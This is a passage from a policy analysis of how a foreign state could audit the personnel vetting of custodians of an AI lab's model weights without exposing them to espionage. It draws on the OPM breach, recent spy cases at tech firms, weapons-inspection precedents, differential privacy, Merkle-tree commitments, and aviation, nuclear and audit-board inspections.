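The best-known consequence for intelligence work came from names missing from the stolen records. The CIA kept its own investigation records, so its officers' files were not among those stolen. Someone who compared the stolen files with a list of American diplomats in Beijing could suspect that any diplomat without a file worked for the CIA. The Washington Post reported in September 2015 that the agency had withdrawn several officers from the Beijing embassy as a precaution. A roster of lab staff could allow similar comparisons. For example, if a custodian had no visible career before joining the lab, the auditing state might suspect a background in intelligence.

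The agency's director also lost her job over the theft, and the government created a new bureau for background investigations in response. An initial contract to protect the victims against identity theft was worth about $133 million. American prosecutors have not publicly shown that China used the records to recruit anyone. But that is only weak evidence that it never did, since a successful recruitment would stay secret and investigators might not be able to tell how the recruiter chose the target.

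If China has the stolen records, it could match them to a lab's roster. The records probably cover most people whom the office investigated from 2000 onwards, and frontier labs hire from the intelligence agencies and other parts of government. If ten of the 60 custodians had clearance investigations before 2015, China could use the roster to find their files among the 21.5 million. The information would be more than a decade old, but the custodians would still have the same siblings, and an old arrest would still be embarrassing.

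### Espionage cases at technology companies in 2026

Former US officials think AI companies are now a priority for foreign spies. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) covers a July hearing of the House Intelligence Committee at which Frank Cilluffo, a former White House homeland security official, said China's Ministry of State Security would be looking at frontier model companies. The Financial Times account that Constantin summarises links this threat to three recent incidents, at Palantir, Nvidia and OpenAI.

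The Palantir case is the closest example of the danger a leaked roster poses. In November 2026 a grand jury indicted Igor D'iu, a Russian national, on charges that include acting as an agent of Russia and interstate stalking. The Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) describes an alleged scheme to gather information about employees of a technology and defence company. *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) identifies the company as Palantir, whose software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia.

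According to Martin, D'iu's handlers sent him "target packages" on particular employees. The packages listed their relatives, careers, home addresses and "strengths and weaknesses", which is close to a summary of a vetting file. D'iu allegedly posed as a food delivery driver, knocked on doors to check who lived there, and followed one woman's car for nearly 30 miles. The handlers had evidently compiled the packages without an audit, but they still had to pay someone to confirm the addresses. Prosecutors say the aim was to target and harass staff because their company helped Ukraine, so the case is stronger evidence of a danger to employees than of an attempt to recruit them. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

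According to Political Wire's *Nvidia Chief Is Seen as Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026), which quotes the New York Times, American officials concluded that an executive at a Singapore-based data centre company was passing information to Beijing. Surveillance reportedly showed that she had become close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The officials' conclusion is based on reported intelligence and is not a court finding. A recruiter also wouldn't need a list of cleared staff to identify the head of Nvidia as a valuable contact.

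Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Tucker (2026) reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* that the company found the device on September 30, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI fired Alfozan and said it had evidence that he planned to place more recorders, but no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

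Prosecutors arguing against bail cited Alfozan's frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They also claimed the Saudi government had booked his family's flights to Riyadh. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his whole bond. The judge first kept him in jail but agreed on November 24 to release him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

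Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026). He is charged with intercepting conversations, not espionage. His lawyer said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence had wrongly presumed their investigation was complete, as Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports.

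In one other AI case, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he stole thousands of pages about Google's AI technology for China's benefit. Ding had secretly founded his own company in China while he worked at Google, so recruiters did not need a staff list to find him.

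In most of these cases, a list of cleared staff would have made little difference. A recruiter can identify a chief executive without one, and an employee who decides to steal secrets can offer them to a foreign government without being approached. A list helps most when an intelligence service wants to reach someone with access to secrets who is little known and hasn't volunteered.

### Naming weapons scientists in Iraq and Iran

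International inspectors have demanded lists of sensitive staff before. UN Security Council Resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002, gave inspectors the right to the names of everyone who worked or had worked on Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and ballistic missile programmes. They could also interview anyone they chose in private, and take that person and their family out of Iraq for the interview.

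Iraq handed over a list in December 2002. The next month Hans Blix, who led the inspections of Iraq's non-nuclear weapons programmes, told the UN Security Council that it contained about 400 names for those programmes. Earlier UN inspectors had known of more than 3,500 people through interviews, documents and other sources. Iraq then added about 80 names. Blix could tell that the list was incomplete only because he had other records to compare it with, and a state auditing a new AI lab might have no such records.

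Iraq also had grounds to worry about where the names would go. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the previous UN inspection commission to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Gunmen killed many Iraqi academics after the 2003 invasion, but there is no good public evidence that the killers used the list. The Security Council had imposed the demand for names on a country facing invasion, and neither the United States nor China would accept a weights agreement on those terms.

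Iran has accused the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of exposing nuclear scientists who were later murdered. Attackers killed five prominent Iranian scientists between 2010 and 2020, and Israel is widely believed to be responsible. After a bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan in January 2012, an Iranian diplomat told the UN that Ahmadi Roshan had recently met IAEA inspectors, and suggested the agency might have leaked information about him. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, replied that the agency had not known Ahmadi Roshan and had never published his name.

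The accusation returned in June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran and, according to the Israeli ambassador to France, killed at least 14 nuclear scientists. Iranian media claimed that captured Israeli documents showed the IAEA had given Israel the names of scientists whom Israel then assassinated. Outsiders have not been able to authenticate these documents. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current head, denied a broader charge that the agency's May report criticizing Iran had given the attack diplomatic cover.

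Israel had other ways to find the scientists. The Security Council had publicly named two of them, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi, in a 2007 sanctions list. Fakhrizadeh died in an ambush in 2020. Abbasi survived a bomb in 2010, went on to run Iran's atomic energy organisation, and died in the June 2025 attacks. In 2018 Israel also stole a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. In August 2025 Iran executed Rouzbeh Vadi after its courts convicted him of giving Israel information about one of the scientists killed in June, though Iranian espionage trials are secret and unreliable.

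The public evidence that IAEA inspectors leaked the names is weak, but the suspicion still did damage. After the attacks, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and inspectors left the country. If a custodian died or defected after an audit, the host state might end the inspections without waiting to learn how the other side had found that person.

An attack on AI engineers is much less likely while the United States and China are at peace. But the auditing state would still have the names if the agreement collapsed or a war began. It might then care more about stopping engineers from rebuilding a damaged lab than about recruiting them.

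### How the files would expose spy-catching

A notice that a clearance has ended could alert China that the United States had caught one of its agents, and the vetting files would also show how. China knows which applicants it sent to an American lab, so it could use the files to see how well the lab's vetting works against them. Suppose five Chinese agents apply for custodian posts and the lab rejects three. The agents can report the rejections themselves, but they may not know whether the lab suspected them or preferred other candidates.

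The files would show Beijing why the three applicants were rejected. They might show that all three had claimed to work for the same company in Singapore, and that an investigator had phoned it and found that the number didn't work. Beijing would then make sure somebody answered the phone when an investigator checked the next applicant's story. The files on the two agents who got through would be just as useful, because they would show which false stories the investigators had believed. Anthropic has warned that people apply to it under false identities, so a lab may well have files like these.

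Monitoring records could reveal even more. Suppose a file shows that security staff questioned an engineer after she copied four gigabytes of data in a day. An agent who learned this would copy less. The auditing state might also learn about a third country's agents and could warn that country or try to recruit the agents itself.

Some of this information becomes public anyway. According to Tucker, the OpenAI conference room had no security camera when someone installed the recorder. The prosecutors' court papers include a still, taken five days after the recorder was discovered, of a man looking behind the television. Anyone planning a similar operation could learn from this not to go back for the device. In the Palantir case, Martin reports that investigators traced D'iu partly through accounts in his own name that contained searches for employees' home addresses.

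But prosecutors choose what to reveal, and they usually reveal it after the operation is over. American courts can also let them replace classified evidence with a summary. An audit of complete files would expose methods that the lab and the government were still using. The government may not share all of those methods even with the companies it is trying to protect. *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, while some executives find the help one-sided.

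### Sealed rooms and pseudonyms

Letting foreign inspectors read the records only in a sealed room, without phones or notes, would reduce these risks, but it would protect the details of a long file much better than a short roster. It would prevent a loss on the scale of the 2015 theft, since nobody can memorise 21.5 million files. But an inspector who memorised ten names a day would know all 60 in six days. The most damaging facts, such as which custodian has a gambling problem or a brother in Shenzhen, are also easy to remember.

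The lab could replace the names with pseudonyms, but a full vetting file would often identify its subject anyway. Suppose a file shows that "Custodian 17" studied in Toronto, once worked for a chip company and joined the lab in a particular spring. If each fact is true of one employee in 15, and the facts are unrelated, then on average fewer than one of the lab's 3,000 employees would match all three by chance. A recruiter could probably find Custodian 17 on LinkedIn within minutes. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postcode, sex and date of birth were enough to identify 87 per cent of Americans.

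Pseudonyms work better on a shortened record that contains only the types of checks, the month or quarter of each, and the outcome. The lab should leave out exact dates, because the date of a first background check might match the start date on someone's profile. It should also leave out the office, because only eight custodians work in Dublin. A recruiter would gain very little from such a record.

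The lab could also prepare for a leak. It would know which 60 people the auditing state knew about, and could warn them about flattering job offers, help them with debts and watch for approaches from recruiters. Protecting 60 people is much easier than protecting 3,000. The host state might also add a few invented custodians to the roster, so that any approach to them would reveal that the auditing state had misused it. But the auditing state would have to agree in advance to a roster with false names on it.

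The lab could also wait to name custodians until two years after they lost access to the weights, and let inspectors check then whether it had vetted them properly. Former custodians would still know useful things about the lab's security, but they could no longer copy the current weights. However, the auditing state might not learn about a serious failure until years after a thief had taken advantage of it.

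Removing or delaying the names also makes a roster much less useful as evidence. An inspector who sees 60 pseudonymous records cannot tell whether they belong to the 60 people who enter the vault, or whether the lab has left out a 61st. Someone would have to match the pseudonyms to real names and to the lab's access logs. If the lab did this, the auditing state would be relying on the organisation it wanted to check.

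## What aggregate figures on vetting can show

A lab could avoid most of the danger of sharing a roster by giving the auditing state only aggregate figures about its custodians. Counts without names mostly fall outside data-protection law, and they don't identify anyone a recruiter could approach. They can help the auditing state notice neglect, such as overdue reviews, but they are much less useful for detecting deliberate deception by a lab or government.

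For the American lab with 60 custodians, five figures would be especially useful:

| Figure | Example | What it would tell the auditing state |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staff with weight access vetted at each level | 58 of 60 have passed the top-level checks | Whether anyone can reach the weights without full vetting |
| Time since last review | 51 of 60 reviewed in the past 13 months | Whether the lab keeps to its own schedule |
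| Refusals | 2 of 25 candidates this year | Whether the vetting ever stops anyone |
| Withdrawals of access | 3 this year | Whether monitoring leads to action |
| Pending cases | 4, one of them open for over a year | Whether the lab has enough investigators |

All five figures depend on whom the lab counts. If 60 people can copy the weights but the lab classes only 50 of them as custodians, it can report that it has vetted 100 per cent of its custodians without vetting the other ten people. The auditing state should therefore ask about everyone whose account can read the weights, whatever their job title.

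Pending cases matter most when the people being vetted already have access. This is common in the US government. The Performance Accountability Council, which runs the government's vetting reforms, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* that about 80 per cent of workers going through vetting can start work before the final decision.

### The US clearance reports

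The closest precedent is an annual report on US security clearances. A 2010 law requires the president to tell Congress how many government employees and contractors hold clearances at each level, and how many gained approval during the year. The U.S. Code also requires the Director of National Intelligence to report, for each intelligence agency, how many people passed and failed, how long undecided cases have been open, and what percentage of investigations ended in a denial or revocation. Both reports must be unclassified, but they can have a classified annex.

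The latest annual report open to the public appears to be ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, an article on a job board's blog, also has the series ending with fiscal year 2019. The public version leaves out the denial rates, so the last available ones come from ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*:

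| Category | Latest figure in the annual reports | Period |
|---|---|---|
| People eligible to see classified information | 4,243,937 | October 2019 |
| Those who actually had access | 2,949,756 | October 2019 |
| Approvals, including renewals | 964,138 | Fiscal year 2019 |
| Denials, as a share of initial cases at each intelligence agency | 0.0 to 5.9 per cent | Fiscal year 2017 |
| Revocations at each intelligence agency | 0.0 to 2.3 per cent | Fiscal year 2017 |
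| Investigations open for over a year at ten intelligence agencies | At most 17 | October 2017 |

The report could have been cancelled or kept from the public. The intelligence director asked Congress to cancel it, and Congress kept it only after public-interest groups objected, according to *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy. The law requires only that the report go to Congress, and the Obama administration chose to make it public (Federation of American Scientists, 2018).

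The public version then became less detailed. ODNI's *2015 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* gave denial rates for seven named agencies. By 2017 the report labelled agencies only as "Agency #1" to "Agency #10", and a spokesman quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2018) said officials had removed information "that might be of value to our adversaries". ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2018 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2019) gave no denial rates, because agencies were still adapting to new reporting rules.

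ODNI released the 2019 report only after a freedom-of-information request, and blacked out the denial rates under a law that protects intelligence sources and methods. The Federation of American Scientists (2021) objected that government-wide totals don't reveal sources or methods. On appeal, ODNI restored the numbers of employees and contractors but not the denial rates.

The government still publishes other vetting statistics every quarter. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for April to June 2026 covers the speed of investigations, the backlog and the share of staff under continuous vetting, but not denials. The supplement also charts the number of people with Defense Department clearances, but excludes four of the department's intelligence agencies.

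A government that hides denial rates from its own public would hesitate, with some reason, to give Beijing the same figures for AI labs. In the earlier example, the lab rejected three of five Chinese agents. If Beijing knows that the lab refuses only 3 per cent of all candidates, it can work out that three refusals out of five would happen by chance about once in 4,000 times, and it then knows that the lab has learned to spot its agents. Still, Washington published these rates for the CIA and the National Security Agency in 2015, so it did not always consider them too dangerous to release.

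### Why refusal rates are ambiguous

In 2015 the CIA denied 8.5 per cent of its initial cases and the FBI denied 0.1 per cent. The gap may partly reflect how the agencies record rejections rather than how strict they are. ODNI explained that the FBI may drop an applicant before the clearance decision, when a suitability review finds something that disqualifies them automatically. The personnel department then cancels the case, so it does not count as a denial. Other agencies weigh everything in the clearance decision itself and so record more denials.

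The same thing could happen at AI labs. Suppose three labs each fill 60 custodian posts. The first gets 100 applicants, turns away 38 after an early interview, vets the other 62 and refuses two. The second also gets 100 applicants, but vets them all and refuses 40. The third gets 62 applicants, does little more than search for them online, and refuses two. The second lab would report a refusal rate of 40 per cent and the first about 3 per cent, although both turned away 40 people. The third would also report about 3 per cent, despite doing far less vetting than the first.

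Counting everyone who applied, including people who withdrew, would distinguish the first lab from the third. But a low rate could still mean the lab attracts unusually reliable people. And if labs knew low rates looked bad, they could encourage a few hopeless candidates to apply and then refuse them.

Larger numbers have the same problem. In fiscal year 2021, the US defence agency that handles many clearances recorded 1,810 denials and revocations against 836,461 decided cases, or about 0.2 per cent. *Security Clearance Denial Rates* gives these figures but cautions that they are not a denial rate, because they mix two outcomes and several kinds of case.

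A lab's figures would also vary a lot by chance. With 20 candidates a year, a lab that refused people at the CIA's 2015 rate would have a 17 per cent chance of refusing nobody in a given year. Over five years and 100 candidates, that chance would fall to about 1 in 7,000, so five years without a refusal would need an explanation.

The other figures depend on definitions too. Withdrawals of access may follow misconduct or just a change of job. In the spring of 2026, US investigations for the most sensitive posts averaged 67 days without the slowest tenth and 82 days with them. Even the number of people with clearances can change for clerical reasons. It fell by 265,523 in fiscal year 2015, mostly because the Defense Department cleaned up its records, which still listed people who had left the military or died.

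"Time since last review" is becoming less informative in the US government, which stopped ordering most periodic reinvestigations in June 2026 and relies on continuous vetting instead. A lab that runs automated record checks every day could truthfully claim that it had reviewed all its custodians within the past day. The auditing state would learn more by asking when a person last examined each file.

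### How small groups leak

Counts that cover very few people can reveal something about individuals. In the 2017 report, Agency #10 had only two investigations open, one of them for more than a year. Anyone who knew who had applied there could probably tell whose case had been open that long.

Replacing agency names with numbers may not hide much either. In 2015 only the CIA, the FBI, the State Department and the National Reconnaissance Office reported processing times for Secret clearances. In 2017 four numbered agencies did, two with denial rates of around 5 per cent and two with 0.2 per cent. The two with the lower rate are probably the FBI and the State Department, which both reported 0.1 per cent in 2015, but this is only a guess because the later report covered three more agencies.

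Successive reports can leak more than either one alone. Suppose the lab publishes running totals every quarter:

| | March report | June report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates decided | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| Refused | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Neither report identifies anyone, but subtracting one from the other shows that the lab decided one case that spring and refused the candidate. This is called a differencing attack. If the auditing state knows from an agent or a colleague's careless online post that a particular engineer was being considered for a custodian role, it now knows that she was refused. One of its recruiters might find her resentful and willing to talk about her colleagues. If she was the state's own agent, it has learned that something went wrong with her application.

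The lab could report once a year and hide any count below five, but readers can sometimes work out the hidden numbers. If the lab reports seven refusals in total and six in California, then London and Dublin had one between them.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, puts a mathematical limit on these leaks. The lab adds random noise to a figure before publishing it, so that the result would be nearly as likely if any one person's record were different. Changing one record can multiply the probability of any published result by at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter. A smaller ε means more privacy.

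One person can change a count by at most 1, so the lab can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. This distribution peaks at zero and falls away evenly on both sides. The chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−εt). With ε = 1, the published count is therefore within about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20) of the true count 95 per cent of the time.

This error is tolerable for a count of 60, which would usually appear as between 57 and 63, but it makes a count of 2 useless, because 2 could easily appear as 5 or even −1. At a single lab, nearly all counts of refusals, withdrawals and pending cases would be about that small.

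In return, the noise protects the engineer. If the auditing state thought it 50 per cent likely that she had been refused, a single noisy count with ε = 1 could raise that to 73 per cent at most, whereas the exact figures made the state certain. But the protection weakens each time the lab publishes a figure that includes her. After four quarterly counts, the values of ε add up to 4 and the limit rises to 98 per cent. To keep the total at 1, the lab would have to use ε = 0.25 each quarter, and the noise would range up to about 12 either way. An annual report would be much more accurate for the same privacy.

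Noise also hides whether every custodian has been vetted, which is what the auditing state most needs to know. One unvetted custodian may be enough for the lab to lose the weights, and differential privacy is designed to make 59 vetted custodians hard to distinguish from 60. The lab would do better to publish this figure exactly. If all 60 have passed, the figure reveals only that each of them passed, which harms nobody.

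### False figures

The greater weakness is that the host state can make up the numbers. An official could write down five plausible figures in a few minutes, and adding noise to them would make them harder to challenge.

The auditing state could check whether the figures are consistent. If the lab had 60 custodians in January, approved nine, withdrew access from two and lost four to other jobs, it should have 63 in December. But honest organisations often fail such checks. The 2017 clearance report states that 92 investigations had been pending for more than 12 months, while its own table shows at most 17. The report seems to have counted every investigation pending for more than eight months.

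GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a larger review by the office that audits the US government for Congress, found many more errors. It examined 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found 118 inaccurate and 73 incomplete, or 63 per cent in all. Five of the seven agencies gave different figures for the same headcount when they had to enter it twice on a form. An auditing state that treated every discrepancy as cheating would therefore make many false accusations.

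GAO found the errors by comparing the totals with the agencies' records of individual cases, but it could not tell whether those records were true. If an agency had done 25 investigations but recorded only 10, GAO would have accepted a total of 10 as correct. ODNI, which collects the statistics, told GAO that it lacked the infrastructure and expertise to conduct audits. A foreign state that received only the totals could not make even this comparison.

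### Sealing the records

A cryptographic commitment would at least stop the lab from secretly rewriting its records later. It uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string.

In January the lab would add a long random number to each of its 60 vetting records and compute the fingerprint of each result. The random numbers prevent anyone from finding a record by guessing its contents and checking whether the fingerprint matches. Without them, if a record contained only a name, a decision and a date, 3,000 employees, two possible decisions and 365 dates would give about 2.2 million possible records, and a laptop could try them all in seconds.

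The lab would then combine the fingerprints in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until it had a single fingerprint to give to the auditing state. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To open one record later, the lab would show the record, its random number and up to six of the intermediate fingerprints. An examiner could recompute the final fingerprint and confirm that nobody had altered the record since January, while the other 59 stayed sealed. This would help a neutral auditor who wanted to sample files.

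If a custodian stole the weights in November, the lab could not add an interview to that person's sealed January record and claim to have been careful. The lab could also attach a zero-knowledge proof, which would show mathematically that a published count follows from the sealed records without revealing them. This would prevent mismatches like those GAO found between totals and case records.

None of this shows that the records were true when the lab sealed them. If the lab invented an interview in January, the fingerprint will match the invented record. The fingerprint also covers only the records the lab chose to include, so it would not reveal a 61st custodian whom the lab never vetted. But the lab would have to prepare its forgeries before it knew which records anyone would ask to see, and could not change them afterwards. If an employee later defected with a copy of a genuine file,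 the auditing state could demand the sealed version and compare the two.

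## International inspections that already examine staff vetting

A sealed record can still be false, and the auditing state could find this out only if someone examined the records and questioned the people who made them. Governments already let outsiders do this in some sensitive fields. Foreign experts review how countries vet airport and nuclear plant workers, and American inspectors read the confidential papers of Chinese accounting firms. Nobody has tried anything similar at a frontier AI lab, but these inspections are the best evidence of what governments will open to foreigners and what persuades them to do it.

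### Background checks on airport staff

Airports have much the same insider problem as AI labs, because a cleaner or baggage handler with the right pass can reach an aircraft. Annex 17 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, requires states to ensure background checks on anyone who gets unescorted access to an airport's restricted areas. The checks cover identity, previous experience and criminal history, as far as national law allows.

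The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits whether states comply with its security standards. It launched these audits in June 2002, after the September 11 attacks. According to an archived Transport Canada page, *International Civil Aviation Organization*, they cover both a government's oversight and the security measures at its airports. Under ICAO's *USAP Principles*, every member state must accept the audits, and trained and certified auditors ask the same questions everywhere. The principles do not mention the files on individual workers. An auditor could ask for proof that an airport had done its background checks, but would have little reason to look closely at one baggage handler, because the audit is meant to assess the state.

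The full report goes only to the audited state and to ICAO staff who need it. According to ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns*, the other members get two charts. One shows how well the state has set up its oversight of aviation security, and the other shows how far it complies with Annex 17.

ICAO has a faster procedure for failures that put flights at immediate risk, including failures to control access to restricted areas. Suppose auditors find that an airport has been giving out passes without background checks, and finish their visit on March 1. If an ICAO committee confirms the finding, the state receives it in writing by March 16 and has until March 31 at the latest to deal with the problem. If it does not, ICAO tells all members that the state has an unresolved security concern but gives no details, so other governments would not learn that the concern was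 about staff.

If China received the same information about the American lab with 60 custodians, it would see a compliance chart and perhaps a warning. A recruiter would learn almost nothing from these, but China would have to trust the AI equivalent of ICAO completely.

The European Commission inspects security at airports in the EU. For the more sensitive jobs, EU rules require a background check that covers criminal records, employment, education and any gaps over at least the past five years, as well as relevant intelligence held by national authorities. Commission inspectors can demand the security documents and data they need to assess compliance, which should include evidence that an airport did these checks. They probably would not see the intelligence, because the authorities need only tell the airport whether the person may have a pass. The Commission sends its inspection report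 to the inspected state, then shares the report and that state's answer with the authorities of the other member states. If the inspectors find a serious enough problem, the Commission alerts all the other member states, which must then consider extra security for flights from that airport.

American law also requires the US government to make its own security assessments of foreign airports with direct flights to the United States, using at least the Annex 17 standards. If an airport falls short and does not improve within 90 days, the government publishes its name and can stop airlines from flying between it and the United States.

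Other governments tolerate these visits because they want the flights. After a bomb destroyed a Russian airliner flying from Sharm el-Sheikh in 2015, killing 224 people, Russia suspended flights to Egypt. Russian experts inspected Egyptian airports repeatedly before flights resumed to Cairo in 2018 and to the Red Sea resorts in 2021. Egypt badly needed the tourists, and both governments wanted to keep bombs off aircraft.

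### Advisory missions to nuclear sites

In nuclear security, foreign experts visit only when a state invites them. The amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material leaves responsibility for protecting nuclear sites entirely with each state. IAEA guidance on insider threats recommends checking people's trustworthiness before giving them access, repeating the checks later, limiting what any one person can access, and having two people present for sensitive work. The SL5 draft for AI labs contains most of the same ideas. But the IAEA guidance is not binding, and it leaves the content of the checks to national law.

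A state can request a mission from the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), which the IAEA set up in 1995. The state and the agency first agree on the scope. A team of experts from several countries then spends about two weeks reading the national rules, visiting a site and interviewing managers and security staff. The team reports how its findings compare with the convention and the IAEA's guidance, and recommends improvements.

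Experts on an IAEA mission can ask how a plant decides whom to trust, but the host state decides which documents they see. They have no right to open an individual reactor operator's vetting file. Their report is confidential unless the host state publishes it, as Canada did after its 2015 mission. The IAEA cannot punish a state that ignores the recommendations. A state may invite a follow-up mission to show that it has acted on them.

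Both the United States and China have hosted such missions. In 2013 a team visited a civilian research reactor near Washington, and in 2017 another visited a nuclear power plant in Zhejiang province. So both governments have already let foreign experts study how they protect nuclear sites, including against insiders. But the governments chose the sites, and neither let the experts into its nuclear weapons complex. A frontier AI lab might resemble a power plant in its ownership, but its government might see it as more like a weapons laboratory.

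Missions like these also can't show a government whether it currently has a disloyal insider. In August 2014, someone at the Doel nuclear power plant in Belgium drained the lubricating oil from a turbine, which wrecked it and shut down the reactor for months. The saboteur was almost certainly an insider. Belgium hosted an IPPAS mission later that year, but its job was to review the country's security system. Investigators have never publicly identified the culprit.

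### American help with vetting in Russia and Pakistan

The United States has helped two other nuclear powers vet people with access to their nuclear weapons. In 1991 Congress created the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme to help secure and dismantle the Soviet arsenal. The programme later supplied Russia's defence ministry with polygraphs and drug and alcohol testing equipment to screen the troops who guarded nuclear warheads.

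The United States thus knew a lot about the methods but may have learned very little about the results. There is no public sign that Russia ever showed American officials the test results or vetting file of a named guard. Russia was secretive even about physical security. GAO reported in 2003 that the ministry had long kept Americans out of the warhead storage sites, so the Pentagon could not check how the Russians were using the fences and other security equipment it had bought for them. The ministry later allowed some visits.

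Russia accepted the help because it was short of money in the 1990s and both sides feared that terrorists might get a warhead. Relations broke down after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and Russia told the United States that it would no longer accept help securing most of its nuclear material.

Pakistan accepted American advice on similar terms. Its personnel reliability programme borrows from the American one. Pakistani officials have said that several intelligence agencies investigate each candidate and that the checks are repeated every two years. In November 2007 The New York Times reported that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million since 2001 on helping Pakistan secure its weapons. But the Pakistanis would not show the Americans how or where they used much of the equipment. They feared that Washington wanted to find the weapons so that it could seize or disable them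 in a crisis. They had some reason to fear this, since American officials have openly discussed what to do if the arsenal fell into the wrong hands.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, was the insider the United States most wanted to examine. In 2004 he confessed on television to passing nuclear technology to other countries, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. His customers included Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan relayed some of his answers to foreign investigators, but it did not let the United States or the IAEA question him directly before he died in 2021. He may have acted with the knowledge of some senior officers, which would explain the refusal. A state will be least willing to let outsiders examine an insider's file when it suspects that its own government was involved in the theft.

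The Russian and Pakistani programmes do suggest that two AI rivals could help each other improve their vetting. American experts could teach a Chinese lab to run better interviews, or Chinese experts could teach an American lab, without either side seeing any staff names. Better vetting at the Chinese lab would make it harder for Russia to steal its model weights, even if the United States could not measure the improvement. But each side might hesitate to explain methods that it also uses to catch the other's spies.

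### American inspectors and Chinese audit papers

Company accounting provides the strongest evidence that a state can let a rival's inspectors read confidential files. Companies that sell shares in the United States must publish accounts audited by an outside accounting firm. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect these auditors.

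The board's inspectors read the firm's working papers rather than repeat the audit. These papers record what the auditors checked, whom they asked and why they accepted the answers. The inspectors then judge whether this work supports the firm's opinion of the accounts. Someone auditing an AI lab's vetting would judge in much the same way whether the interview notes and credit checks support a decision to grant access.

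China kept the PCAOB out for years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022), Chinese rules from 2009 limited access to audit papers on national security grounds. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, but the PCAOB found that China was not letting it see enough. In December 2021 it formally ruled that it could not do its job there. It complained that Chinese authorities had insisted they could open the papers only under a cooperative agreement, while taking positions that kept any such agreement from being finished or carried out. For more than a decade, China's position was close to "we cannot allow this", though its own government could have changed that at any time.

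Congress changed the incentives with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020. If Chinese authorities obstructed inspections for three years in a row, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would ban trading in the shares of the companies concerned. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 200 Chinese companies worth some $1.3 trillion traded on American exchanges, and the first bans could have come in 2024. The Service concluded that the act had probably prompted Beijing to negotiate. Erica Williams, then chair of the PCAOB, said in a statement that the access was possible only because of this leverage.

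The two governments signed a Statement of Protocol on August 26, 2022. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), released that day, sets out three conditions for complete access. The board alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, its inspectors would see complete working papers and keep what they needed, and they could interview anyone who had worked on the audits.

The board then tested whether China would keep its word. A second PCAOB *FACT SHEET* (2022), from December, describes how more than 30 staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks. They inspected KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, and deliberately included kinds of audits China had previously refused to open, such as those of large state-owned companies. On the first day of fieldwork one firm disclosed new information, and the inspectors added another audit to their list. They examined eight audits and thousands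 of pages, and took copies away. As the South China Morning Post reported, China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection.

The inspectors found that in seven of the eight audits, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion of the accounts. Gensler, then chair of the SEC, stressed that the board's ruling covered only access, not the quality of the audits.

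China also had ways to keep its most sensitive companies outside the board's inspections. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which over time ends the board's power to inspect. A government that signed a weights agreement might similarly move its most secret model to a military laboratory that the agreement did not cover.

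### View-only access to personal data

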